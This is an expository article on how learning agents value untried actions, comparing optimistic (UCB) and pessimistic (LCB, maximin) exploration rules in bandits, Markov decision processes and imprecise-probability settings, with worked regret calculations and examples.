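# Optimism and pessimism in exploration by learning agents

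## The problem of valuing what has not been tried

Optimism and pessimism are two rules a learning agent can use to value an action whose results it does not yet know. An optimistic agent assumes the highest value its evidence allows, and a pessimistic agent assumes the lowest. The choice matters because an agent sees only the outcome of the action it takes, so if it underrates an untried action, it may never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. Choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome is called exploration, and choosing the action that already looks best is called exploitation.

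*Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, gives the example of a traveller who can try the local food or eat at a familiar chain. A traveller who thinks the local food might be superb tries it, and after a few meals knows roughly how good it is. One who assumes the worst stays with the chain and may miss much better food. Pessimism is still useful when an agent has only a fixed set of data, where it carries provable guarantees. Infra-Bayesian agents, a recent family of designs, assume the worst case within each hypothesis but average or are optimistic across hypotheses.

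### Bandits, policies and regret

The simplest setting for all this is the bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms"), each with unknown rewards, where the agent sees only the chosen arm's outcome. William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind; he disliked trials that went on assigning treatments blindly while one drug was visibly doing better. The name came in the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush moved from mice in a T-shaped maze to people at a slot machine with two levers. If $A_t$ is the arm the agent pulls in round $t$ and $X_t$ the reward it receives, the standard version of the problem is

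$$X_t \sim P_{A_t}, \qquad t = 1, \dots, n.$$

Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each pull of the arm draws a reward independently from that distribution. The horizon, $n$, is the number of rounds.

Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a player who has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, and the right one paid 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 4 dollars and 2 dollars, and ten pulls remain. The player must decide whether to stay with the left lever or try the right one a few more times, in case its low average was bad luck.

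An answer to that question is a policy, a rule that turns everything seen so far into the next action:

$$A_t = \pi(A_1, X_1, \dots, A_{t-1}, X_{t-1}).$$

A policy may ignore its input, as "always pull left" does, or use it, as in "pull each lever three more times, then keep to the one with the higher average". It may also randomise.

To score a policy one needs a benchmark, and regret is the reward a stated benchmark would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. In the standard bandit the benchmark is the arm with the highest mean reward, $\mu^*$, pulled in every round:

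$$R_n = n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\right].$$

This is the expected amount the agent loses by not having known the best arm from the start. The agent cannot calculate it, since it does not know $\mu^*$; regret is a measure for whoever is analysing the agent. It can be split by arm. Let $\Delta_a$ be the gap between the best mean and the mean of arm $a$, and let $T_a(n)$ be the number of times the agent pulls $a$. Then $R_n = \sum_a \Delta_a \mathbb{E}[T_a(n)]$, so thirty pulls of an arm whose mean is one dollar below the best add thirty dollars of regret. Exploring a bad arm therefore adds regret, but so does neglecting a good one, and the regret from neglect keeps growing for as long as the neglect lasts. The usual minimum requirement for a learner is that $R_n/n$, the average regret per round, should go to zero as the horizon grows.

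Bandits leave out planning, because today's choice has no effect on what is on offer tomorrow. A Markov decision process puts that effect in. The agent observes a state $S_t$, takes an action, receives a reward that depends on both, and moves to a new state:

$$S_{t+1} \sim P_{A_t}(S_t, \cdot).$$

The current state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. For example, the ingredients a brewery orders now determine what it can brew next month. The brewery's policy takes the states and the past actions and rewards as input.

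Exploration is more dangerous in a Markov decision process than in a bandit, where a bad pull wastes only one round. A Markov decision process can contain a trap, a set of states with no way out, and a learner can discover that an action leads into a trap only by taking it. Lattimore and Szepesvári call it hopeless to compete with a fully informed agent when traps exist, and for most of their treatment they assume there are none. Any argument that exploration does little harm relies heavily on that assumption.

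### What a finite record supports

"The best the evidence allows" needs a definition before an agent can act on it. The usual one is the top of a confidence interval, a range computed from the data that contains the true mean with a chosen probability. Suppose the agent has pulled an arm $m$ times, with average reward $\hat\mu$, and every reward lies in a range of width $w$. If the draws are independent and $m$ was settled in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

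$$|\mu - \hat\mu| \le w\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The true mean $\mu$ is probably close to the observed average, and "close" tightens with the square root of the number of pulls. (In a real bandit $m$ depends on earlier rewards, and the formula then needs a correction.)

If every pull pays between 0 and 10 dollars, five pulls of each of the two levers leave a margin of about 6 dollars either way at 95 per cent confidence. The left lever's mean could be anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars, and the right lever's anywhere from 0 to about 8. So ten pulls settle almost nothing about which lever is better, whatever the averages are. After 500 pulls of one lever, its margin would be about 60 cents.

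The UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm ranks arms by the top of each arm's confidence interval, while its pessimistic counterpart, LCB (lower confidence bound), ranks them by the bottom. The two rankings nearly agree when there is a lot of data on every arm. They differ most on an arm with no data, whose interval is the whole range of possible rewards.

### Uncertainty without a probability

The interval shrinks because every pull is a draw from the same distribution. An agent may not be able to assume this. It may also have no grounds for assigning any one probability to the possibilities it faces, a condition called ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty.

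*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) works through the classic illustration of this problem, the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value the bets on red and black equally within each urn, but they value both bets on the second urn less than either bet on the first. No single probability of red in the second urn can reproduce these valuations. If that probability is $q$, the bet on red is worth $100q$ dollars and the bet on black is worth $100(1-q)$ dollars. These values add up to 100 dollars, so they cannot both be below 50 dollars, the value of each bet on the first urn.

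A set of probabilities can reproduce it. For the second urn, take

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,p : q_{\min} \le p(\text{red}) \le q_{\max}\,\}.$$

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents ambiguity. Every distribution in it remains possible, and none has more weight than another. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. Kosoy points out that imposing these conditions loses nothing, because adding the boundary and the mixtures to any set does not change its worst case.

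The worst case itself has a name. The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ is its smallest expected value over the credal set:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathcal{M}}[f] = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_p[f].$$

The lower expectation is the average payoff an agent can count on whichever distribution in the set is correct. If the probability of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on the second urn has a lower expectation of 40 dollars, compared with 50 for the first urn, and the pattern in people's valuations is no longer paradoxical. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper expectation. When there are finitely many outcomes, the lower expectations of all quantities determine the credal set, as *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) sets out.

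Pessimistic choice then takes one line. If action $a$ brings reward $r(a, x)$ when the outcome is $x$, the maximin rule is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(a, x)].$$

Choose the action whose guaranteed expected reward is largest; the amount it guarantees is the maximin value.

In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) applies the rule to a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. Three of his six options are enough to show how it works.

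| Option | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| Hedged bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Maximin picks the sure payment, and best-case choice picks the bet on tails. Adding the other three options changes neither result. But whatever the coin's true probability of heads, one of the two bets has a higher expected gain than the sure payment. This is the bet on tails if heads is less likely than 40 per cent, and the hedged bet otherwise. An agent that can randomise can also slightly improve its worst-case expected gain by taking the bet on tails one time in five and the hedged bet the other four, which gives an expected 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. This improvement requires that the coin's probability does not depend on which bet the agent ends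 up with.

Troffaes describes maximin as the best play in a game against nature, where nature picks whichever distribution in the credal set is worst for the agent. "Nature" is the conventional name for whatever fixes the outcomes. It need not be an actual opponent, and for Kosoy the imagined opponent only represents aversion to the part of the uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify.

Data can sometimes reduce ambiguity. If someone repeatedly draws a ball from the second urn and puts it back, the mix of colours will become clear and the credal set can shrink towards a single distribution. This cannot happen if someone else may restock the urn between draws. So the absence of a probability does not settle whether data will help. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) classify uncertainty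 by whether it comes with reasonable prior weights. An agent can average over uncertainty that does, but the rest leaves it exposed to the worst case.

Kosoy's framework separates unknown quantities that stay fixed from those that may change each round. Her example is a program that sets the traffic lights in a small town with a beach and a cinema. Residents make a constant average number of leisure trips, which the program does not know at first. How those trips split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights. The program can learn the total from daily traffic counts, but it cannot learn tomorrow's split, because the model puts no limit on how the split may change from day to day.

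Each possible value of the total gives a hypothesis that assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes (a credal set) instead of a single distribution. This may be called a credal-set hypothesis. The program can learn which hypothesis is true, but not which distribution in the set will determine the next outcome.

### Two arms and ten rounds

A much smaller problem has the same structure. An agent has ten rounds and two arms. Arm A always pays 0.5. (Lattimore and Szepesvári call a two-arm problem with one known, fixed payoff a one-armed bandit.) Arm B is of a good kind or a bad kind, and it stays that kind for all ten rounds. Write $m_t$ for B's expected reward in round $t$. Then

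$$m_t \in [0.7,\, 0.9] \ \text{if B is good}, \qquad m_t \in [0.1,\, 0.3] \ \text{if B is bad}.$$

Nature picks a point in the range each round, and past rounds don't constrain its choice. After the first pull of B, the agent knows the kind but still has no information about where in the range later rewards will fall. That pull takes up a round and yields a reward like any other.

The agent knows all of this except B's kind and nature's choices of position within the range. Uncertainty about the kind can be removed by data, here with a single observation. Ambiguity about the position remains however often the agent pulls. The good range lies entirely above A's 0.5 and the bad range entirely below it, so once the agent knows B's kind, it also knows which arm is better. The set-up gives no probability that B is good, so anyone using a rule that needs one must supply it.

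Three policies cover the behaviour of interest:

- Always A: pull A in all ten rounds.
- Always B: pull B in all ten rounds, whatever the first pull reveals.
- Try B once: pull B in the first round, then keep to B if it is good and switch to A for the other nine rounds if it is bad.

B's expected reward per round is 0.9 in the best case and 0.1 in the worst. An agent that assumes the best case will try B, while one that assumes the worst will avoid it and never learn which case is true.

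## How optimism drives exploration

The UCB algorithm repeats one short calculation in every round. For each arm the agent computes an index: the arm's average reward so far, plus a width that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. It pulls the arm with the highest index, observes the reward, and updates that arm's average and pull count. For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, used the index

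$$U_a = \hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{m_a}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward of arm $a$, $m_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls of all arms. The UCB1 version starts by pulling every arm once so that each has an average. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the optimistic index as a way to combine two reasons for pulling an arm, that its estimated reward is high and that the estimate is unreliable. Because of the logarithm, the width of a neglected arm slowly grows while the agent pulls other arms, so the agent eventually comes back to it.

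The slot-machine player has pulled each lever five times, averaging 4 dollars on the left and 2 dollars on the right. Rewards range from 0 to 10 dollars, so the width is ten times the one in the formula. The left lever then pays nothing twice in a row.

| Pulls so far | Left: average + width | Right: average + width | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 + 9.60 = 13.60 | 2.00 + 9.60 = 11.60 | Left |
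| 11 | 3.33 + 8.94 = 12.27 | 2.00 + 9.79 = 11.79 | Left |
| 12 | 2.86 + 8.43 = 11.28 | 2.00 + 9.97 = 11.97 | Right |

The player goes back to the right lever even though its average is still the lower of the two. (Indices above 10 dollars are impossible as means, but the algorithm only uses their order.)

### Why a worse arm stops looking attractive

Kosoy argues that an agent loses nothing if its optimistic estimate is accurate, because it is then in its best case. If the estimate is inaccurate, the agent gains data that shrink the arm's confidence interval, and the interval can shrink only so far.

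The proof makes this precise. Suppose for the moment that every average lies within one width of the true mean. Then the best arm's index is at least its true mean $\mu^*$. If the agent pulls a worse arm $a$ instead, the index of $a$ must be at least $\mu^*$ too. But that index is at most the true mean $\mu_a$ plus two widths, one because the average may be too high and one because the algorithm adds a width on top. So the gap $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ satisfies

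$$\Delta_a \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{m_a}}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad m_a \le \frac{8\ln t}{\Delta_a^2}.$$

Once the agent has pulled arm $a$ more often than this, it will not choose it again unless some average is off by more than its width. For a fixed number of rewards, the probability that the average errs by that much in a given direction is at most $t^{-4}$. Auer and colleagues add up these probabilities over every pair of pull counts the two arms could have in round $t$, and then over all rounds. This also takes care of the complication that pull counts depend on earlier rewards. The total comes to at most $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3 extra pulls, and so over $n$ rounds

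$$\mathbb{E}[T_a(n)] \le \frac{8\ln n}{\Delta_a^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that if the width is too small, the best arm's index can fall below its true mean after a few unlucky pulls. The agent may then stop pulling that arm and lose a fixed amount in every remaining round. If the width is too large, the agent wastes pulls on bad arms.

Very little of this argument is specific to UCB1. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces the proofs for several optimistic algorithms to the same two steps. First, the width of a worse arm's confidence interval eventually falls below a fixed fraction of the arm's gap. After that, the algorithm can choose the arm again only if an estimate has fallen outside its confidence interval. The only probabilistic part of the proof is a guarantee that the intervals hold. The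 argument doesn't cover adversarial bandits, where rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round.

### How much regret this allows

Each pull of arm $a$ costs $\Delta_a$ in expectation, so multiplying the bound on pulls by the gap and summing over the worse arms gives

$$R_n \le \sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a.$$

In one two-armed bandit problem, the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and otherwise give 0. Over 100,000 rounds, UCB1 pulls the worse arm at most about 1,028 times in expectation, which keeps its regret below about 308. An agent that divided its pulls evenly would have a regret of 15,000. UCB1 doesn't need to know the gap between the two probabilities in advance.

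Small gaps make the bound useless, because $\Delta_a$ is in the denominator. With 100,000 rounds and two arms, a gap below about 0.03 gives a figure larger than the agent would lose by pulling the worse arm every time. The remedy is to treat small and large gaps separately. Pick a threshold $\Delta$. Arms with gaps below it cost at most $n\Delta$ between them, however often the agent pulls them. With $k$ arms in all, the others cost at most $8k\ln n/\Delta$, plus the small constant term. Setting $\Delta = \sqrt{8k\ln n/n}$ makes these two amounts equal, and then

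$$R_n \le 4\sqrt{2kn\ln n} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a.$$

This holds whatever the gaps are. Regret per round still goes to zero, though more slowly than under the logarithmic bound.

### How close this comes to the best possible

Any agent that does well on every problem must sometimes pull arms that look bad. The chance that the data are still misleading after $m$ pulls of an arm falls roughly exponentially in $m\Delta_a^2$. Being misled can add as much as $n\Delta_a$ to the regret, so the agent needs on the order of $\ln n/\Delta_a^2$ pulls of that arm to make the risk acceptable.

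Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the exact version in 1985. For a policy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $n$ on every problem in the class, and under mild conditions on the reward distributions, the expected number of pulls of a worse arm is asymptotically at least

$$\frac{\ln n}{D(p_a \,\|\, p^*)}.$$

The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from arm $a$ can be told apart from data from the best arm. The condition on policies is needed because a policy that always pulls the left lever has no regret when the left lever is best.

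UCB1 therefore has the right rate of growth, but its constant is loose. Auer and colleagues note that the divergence is at least $2\Delta_a^2$, so the leading term of their bound is at least 16 times the ideal one. For the arms that pay with probability 0.9 and 0.6, it is about 28 times the ideal, at 1,023 pulls compared with 37. These are guarantees, and actual performance may be better. A narrower width and a more careful proof close the gap in some cases. For example, Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse a version of UCB whose leading constant is optimal for normally distributed rewards with variance one.

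Regret also has a worst-case lower bound, which Kosoy quotes for rewards of −1 or 1. For every policy and horizon $n$, some $k$-armed bandit makes the expected regret at least $\sqrt{kn}/10$. The hard cases have gaps of about $\sqrt{k/n}$, which are too small to detect reliably in $n$ rounds but still add up to a regret of about $\sqrt{kn}$. UCB's worst-case upper bound is larger by a constant and a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$, and a modified algorithm removes the logarithm.

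Lai and Robbins had also used upper confidence bounds to design policies that reach the lower bound they proved. Their index was hard to compute because it depended on the entire sequence of rewards from an arm. They analysed it only for particular families of distributions and in the limit of long horizons. In 1995, Rajeev Agrawal simplified the index to a function of the arm's total reward, though this made the constant in the regret larger in some cases. Auer and colleagues built UCB1 from Agrawal's index and proved a regret bound that holds after any number of rounds, for any reward distributions on a known bounded range.

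### Exploring without a bonus

A greedy agent leaves out the width and pulls the arm with the highest average reward. If it starts by pulling each arm once in the 0.9 and 0.6 problem, there is a 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, chance that the better arm gives a reward of 0 and the worse arm gives a reward of 1. The better arm's average is then 0 and the worse arm's average always stays above 0, so the agent never pulls the better arm again. These runs alone contribute about 1,800 to the expected regret over 100,000 rounds, nearly six times UCB1's guarantee.

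*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes such failures as typical for bandits with a finite number of arms. It also recounts proofs that the failures can persist when the agent starts with many samples of each arm or is modestly optimistic. A slight upward bias is therefore not enough to prevent them. The confidence width in UCB works because it is large for exactly the arms the agent has little data on.

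Greedy choice can still succeed when the agent knows in advance how the arms' rewards constrain one another. For such problems, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for greedy regret to grow more slowly than the horizon. The condition concerns what the agent can identify from the known constraints. When it holds, almost any sensible algorithm also succeeds, so greedy choice works only on problems that are easy in this sense.

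Having many good arms also reduces the need for optimism. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) analyses an agent that picks arms at random, favouring those with higher estimated rewards but ignoring how uncertain the estimates are. When many arms are near-optimal, this agent can do almost as well as a greedy one, because it doesn't need to find the single best arm.

An agent can explore more directly by choosing some actions at random. If it pulls a random arm with a fixed probability, its regret grows linearly because it never stops making random pulls. Auer and colleagues show that reducing this probability in proportion to $1/t$ gives logarithmic regret, but their rule requires a lower bound on the gap in mean reward between the two best arms. In their experiments, this rule usually beat the UCB variants when well tuned, but its performance fell quickly when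 the tuning was off. UCB1-Tuned, a variant of UCB1, came close to the best results without parameter adjustment, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes the randomness depend on the agent's uncertainty. In each round, the agent draws one hypothesis about the arms from its current probability distribution and pulls the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true. An arm the agent knows little about sometimes gets a high draw, so the agent tries it without an added bonus. As evidence accumulates, the draws settle near the true means and exploration fades. For rewards of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling also reaches the Lai–Robbins bound asymptotically. Unlike UCB, it needs a prior.

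### Optimism when actions have lasting effects

In a Markov decision process the agent has to be optimistic about where an action leads as well as what it pays. One approach keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_t$ of models that the data have not ruled out and plans for the most favourable:

$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_{\pi}\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, usually with later rewards discounted. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Model Based Interval Estimation, whose set contains every model with transition probabilities inside confidence intervals.

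UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, works in the same way and recomputes its policy only when the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled. R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, uses a cruder rule that assigns the highest possible reward to any state–action pair the agent has tried fewer than a set number of times. UCBVI, by Azar, Osband and Munos, works backwards from the end of an episode instead of searching over models. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state–action pair, and the bonus shrinks as the agent visits that pair more often.

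For UCRL2, regret over $T$ steps is with high probability at most of the order

$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln T}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The diameter $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy for that journey. Bandit bounds have the same square-root growth. But if the environment contains a trap, some journeys are impossible, so $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

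An optimistic agent that plans ahead can cross a stretch of poor rewards to reach a state that might be better. Sunehag and Hutter describe six states in a line. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0. The reward is −1 per step in the four middle states, and either +1 or −1 per step at the right end, depending on which of two environments the agent is in. Suppose a reward $i$ steps ahead counts for $0.9^i$ as much as an immediate one. If the right end is good, walking there and staying is worth about 3.1. If it is bad, walking there and back is worth about −6.1. An agent that gives the two environments equal probability values the trip at −1.5 and stays where it is. An optimistic agent acts on the higher value, 3.1, and walks to the right end. If the right end is bad, the agent takes the 6.1 loss once, then stays at the left end.

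### Optimism in general environments

Sunehag and Hutter extend the rule to environments where the next observation may depend on the entire history. In the simplest case, the agent has a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of deterministic environments that includes the true one. It picks the environment and policy that together have the highest value, and follows that policy until an observation contradicts the chosen environment. It then discards every contradicted environment and picks again.

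The reasoning is the same as for UCB. As long as no observation contradicts the chosen environment, the agent receives exactly the rewards it expected, and no policy in the true environment could have a higher value. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so there can be at most $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ of them. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.9 in the line example), the number of steps at which the agent's policy falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best available value is at most

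$$\frac{|\mathcal{M}|-1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

With ten environments, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 414 steps. It grows with the number of environments, and realistic classes are very large. Sunehag and Hutter reduce the bound by building environments out of "laws" that each predict part of the next observation. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can eliminate every environment that contains it, so the bound grows with the number of laws instead. For example, twenty unknown binary features that never change give more than a million possible environments but only 40 laws, one for each value of each feature.

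These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that has destroyed all its prospects satisfies them easily, since nothing better is available to it. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that a cautious agent could first exclude any action that leads to disaster in some environment in its class, and then choose optimistically among the rest. They also point out that this fails when one of two actions leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, and the agent cannot tell which, because the cautious step would exclude both.

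### Making room for optimism in the axioms

Standard axioms of rational choice rule out this kind of optimism. Sunehag and Hutter state them in terms of bets, where a bet $x$ lists a payoff for each outcome and $-x$ is the other side. The axioms require an agent to accept $x$ exactly when it rejects $-x$, apart from bets it regards as exactly even. It must also accept sure gains and any combination of bets it accepts separately. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it had a single probability distribution and accepted bets with positive expected value.

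An optimistic agent might accept both sides of a bet. Sunehag and Hutter therefore weaken the symmetry condition so that an agent that rejects $x$ must accept $-x$, but may accept both. The consistency requirement on combinations now applies to rejected bets. The resulting agent behaves as if it had a set of distributions and accepted any bet with positive expected value under at least one of them. Reversing the roles of acceptance and rejection gives axioms for a pessimistic agent, which accepts only bets that are favourable under every distribution.

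Sunehag and Hutter defend the weaker condition by appealing to the learner's situation. Several bets that an optimist would accept one by one can add up to a sure loss, but this agent takes only one bet at a time. It may also see an outcome only if it accepts the bet, and what it learns early can raise its later earnings. This is a good reason to allow exploration, though it does not show that optimism is the best way to explore. An agent with a single prior can also value information if it plans over its whole future, but Sunehag and Hutter have in mind agents that cannot compute that far ahead.

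The weaker axioms still exclude some kinds of exploration. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores purely to reduce uncertainty would choose the first, because its range is wider, even though its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An optimist would never choose the first over the second, but it would choose an option with a range of 0.2 to 0.85 over either of them.

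### When the informative arm is a poor one

Optimism directs exploration towards actions that might be best. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook, this usually works when each action gives information about its own quality and none about the quality of others. If the first condition fails, an optimistic agent may not learn at all. If the second fails, it may neglect an action that is plainly bad but highly informative.

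Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, construct an example with three arms whose mean rewards depend on two unknown numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

| Arm | Mean reward | True value when $\theta_1=1,\ \theta_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $\theta_1$ | 1 |
| Informative | $\theta_2$ | 0 |
| Near-best | $(1-\varepsilon)\theta_1 + 8\alpha\varepsilon\theta_2$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |

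The constant $\alpha$ controls the size of the agent's confidence set, and $\varepsilon$ is small. The near-best arm would be better if $\theta_2$ were larger than $\theta_1/(8\alpha)$. To rule this out, the agent can measure $\theta_2$ by pulling the informative arm. Each pull adds 1 to the regret. About $128\alpha^2\ln n$ pulls are enough, and the lowest achievable regret is of that size.

An optimistic agent stops pulling the informative arm much sooner, after about $4\alpha\ln n$ pulls, because even its most favourable estimate of that arm is then below 1. It must then distinguish the two good arms by pulling the near-best one, whose reward differs from the best by only $\varepsilon$. That takes on the order of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ pulls and adds on the order of $\ln n/\varepsilon$ to regret. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, the optimistic agent's regret can exceed the best policy's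 by any factor. Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because a draw that makes the informative arm look best soon becomes extremely unlikely.

The result concerns the long run on a fixed problem. Mistaking the near-best arm for the best loses only $\varepsilon$ per round, so the loss builds up slowly, and both methods remain close to optimal by the worst-case standard. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an algorithm that reaches the best long-run rate. It estimates the gaps, calculates how often to pull each arm to confirm them, and falls back on UCB if the estimates prove wrong. They describe it as extremely naive and leave a practical version to later work.

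### The optimistic agent with two arms and ten rounds

In the ten-round problem, B's best case before any pulls is 0.9, well above the 0.5 that A always gives, so an optimistic agent tries B. If B is good, its range is 0.7 to 0.9 and the agent keeps pulling it. If B is bad, its range is 0.1 to 0.3 and the agent switches to A. Optimism therefore leads the agent to try B once without having to estimate the probability that B is good.

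If B is bad, the agent earns between 4.6 and 4.8 in expectation, which is 0.2 to 0.4 less than from A alone. If B is good, the agent earns between 7 and 9, which is 2 to 4 more than from A alone. Thompson sampling would also try B eventually, but with a prior probability of one half that B is good, it would pull A first half the time.

The usual argument for optimism covers only part of this problem, because pulls after the first never narrow B's range. An agent that assumes 0.9 can receive 0.7 in every round and never have reason to revise its estimate. This does no harm here, because A pays only 0.5. If A paid 0.8, the optimistic agent could keep pulling a good B for all ten rounds and get 0.1 less each time than A would have paid.

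## How worst-case choice stops exploration

The LCB algorithm uses the same averages and widths as UCB, but it subtracts the width:

$$L_a = \hat\mu_a - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{m_a}}.$$

The agent pulls the arm with the highest lower bound $L_a$. An untried arm's lower bound is the lowest possible reward, so the agent pulls another arm. It gets no data on the untried arm, so that arm's lower bound never rises.

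In the slot-machine example used for UCB, the lower bounds after five pulls of each lever are −5.60 for the left and −7.60 for the right. As with UCB, only the order matters, so an LCB player pulls the left lever. The left lever then pays nothing twice. Its average drops from 4.00 to 2.86 dollars, but the two extra pulls also narrow its width, so its lower bound rises slightly to −5.57. The right lever's lower bound falls to −7.97. A UCB player would now switch to the right lever, but an LCB player stays on the left. The logarithm in the width raises the upper bounds of neglected arms, which eventually brings UCB back to them, but it also reduces their lower bounds, which moves LCB further from choosing them.

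If LCB underrates an arm, only more pulls of that arm could correct the estimate, and LCB won't make them unless every other arm comes to look worse. It can, however, abandon an arm whose rewards turn out lower than expected.

### Regret that grows with every round

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) calculates how much regret this can cause. The learner starts with a set of samples collected beforehand and then plays $n$ rounds. Suppose one arm has no samples and a mean reward of 1, while every other arm has samples and always gives a reward of 0. LCB never pulls the good arm, so its regret is $n$, the largest possible.

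LCB can still get stuck on a worse arm when it starts with a few samples of every arm. Suppose the best arm has $m$ samples, fewer than any other arm, and its rewards are normally distributed with variance one and mean $0.5 + 1/\sqrt{m}$ (capped at 1). A second arm always gives exactly 0.5, and any others always give 0. If the best arm's sample average is below 0.5, which happens with probability more than 0.15, LCB starts with the second arm and never switches, because pulling that arm changes neither arm's average. With 25 samples, for example, the best arm has a mean of 0.7, so an LCB agent stuck on the second arm loses an average of 0.2 per round. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.03 per round, or 300 over 10,000 rounds.

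Let $k$ be the number of arms, $m_{\min}$ the smallest number of free samples on any arm, and $\delta$ the error probability that sets the width of the intervals. The largest expected regret over all such problems then satisfies

$$\min\left(0.07\,n,\ \frac{0.15\,n}{\sqrt{m_{\min}}}\right) \le R_n^{\text{LCB}} \le n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(k/\delta)}{m_{\min}}} + 2n^2\delta.$$

The last term is small if the designer chooses a small $\delta$, such as $1/n^2$. Both sides then grow at least in proportion to $n$. The free samples determine roughly how much LCB can lose per round, and playing longer doesn't reduce it. Sentenac and colleagues define an arm's lower bound as the highest value it has had so far, so it never falls. The arm LCB picks in the first round therefore keeps the highest lower bound, and apart from ties the algorithm never switches arms.

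Their simulations include a bandit with 20 arms. Ten arms start with 200 samples each and have a mean of 0.5. The other ten start with no samples, and one of them has a mean of 0.75. LCB stays with the sampled arms and loses 0.25 per round, which adds up to 500 over 2,000 rounds. UCB has much lower regret by then, though LCB does better over 200 rounds, when UCB is still exploring.

### Why planning further ahead doesn't help

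LCB ranks arms by their reward in the next round, without counting the value of information. A more capable agent could rank whole policies, including those that try an arm and then choose later arms based on the result. Its maximin calculation for the ten-round problem is as follows.

| Policy | Worst total if B is good | Worst total if B is bad | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
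| Always B | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Try B once | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If B is bad, one pull of B at 0.1 and nine pulls of A at 0.5 total 4.6. Pulling A all ten times guarantees 5, so an agent that chooses by the worst case never tries B.

A longer horizon doesn't change the agent's choice. Over $n$ rounds, always choosing A guarantees $0.5n$, while trying B once guarantees $0.5n - 0.4$. With a million rounds, the agent would turn down a possible gain of at least 200,000 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4. Randomising doesn't help either, because trying B with probability $p$ lowers the guarantee by $0.4p$.

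The same reasoning applies well beyond this example. Suppose a safe policy earns the same amount in every environment the agent considers possible, and in one of those environments, $\nu_0$, no other policy earns more. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\min_{\nu} V^{\pi}_{\nu} \;\le\; V^{\pi}_{\nu_0} \;\le\; V^{\text{safe}}_{\nu_0} \;=\; \min_{\nu} V^{\text{safe}}_{\nu}.$$

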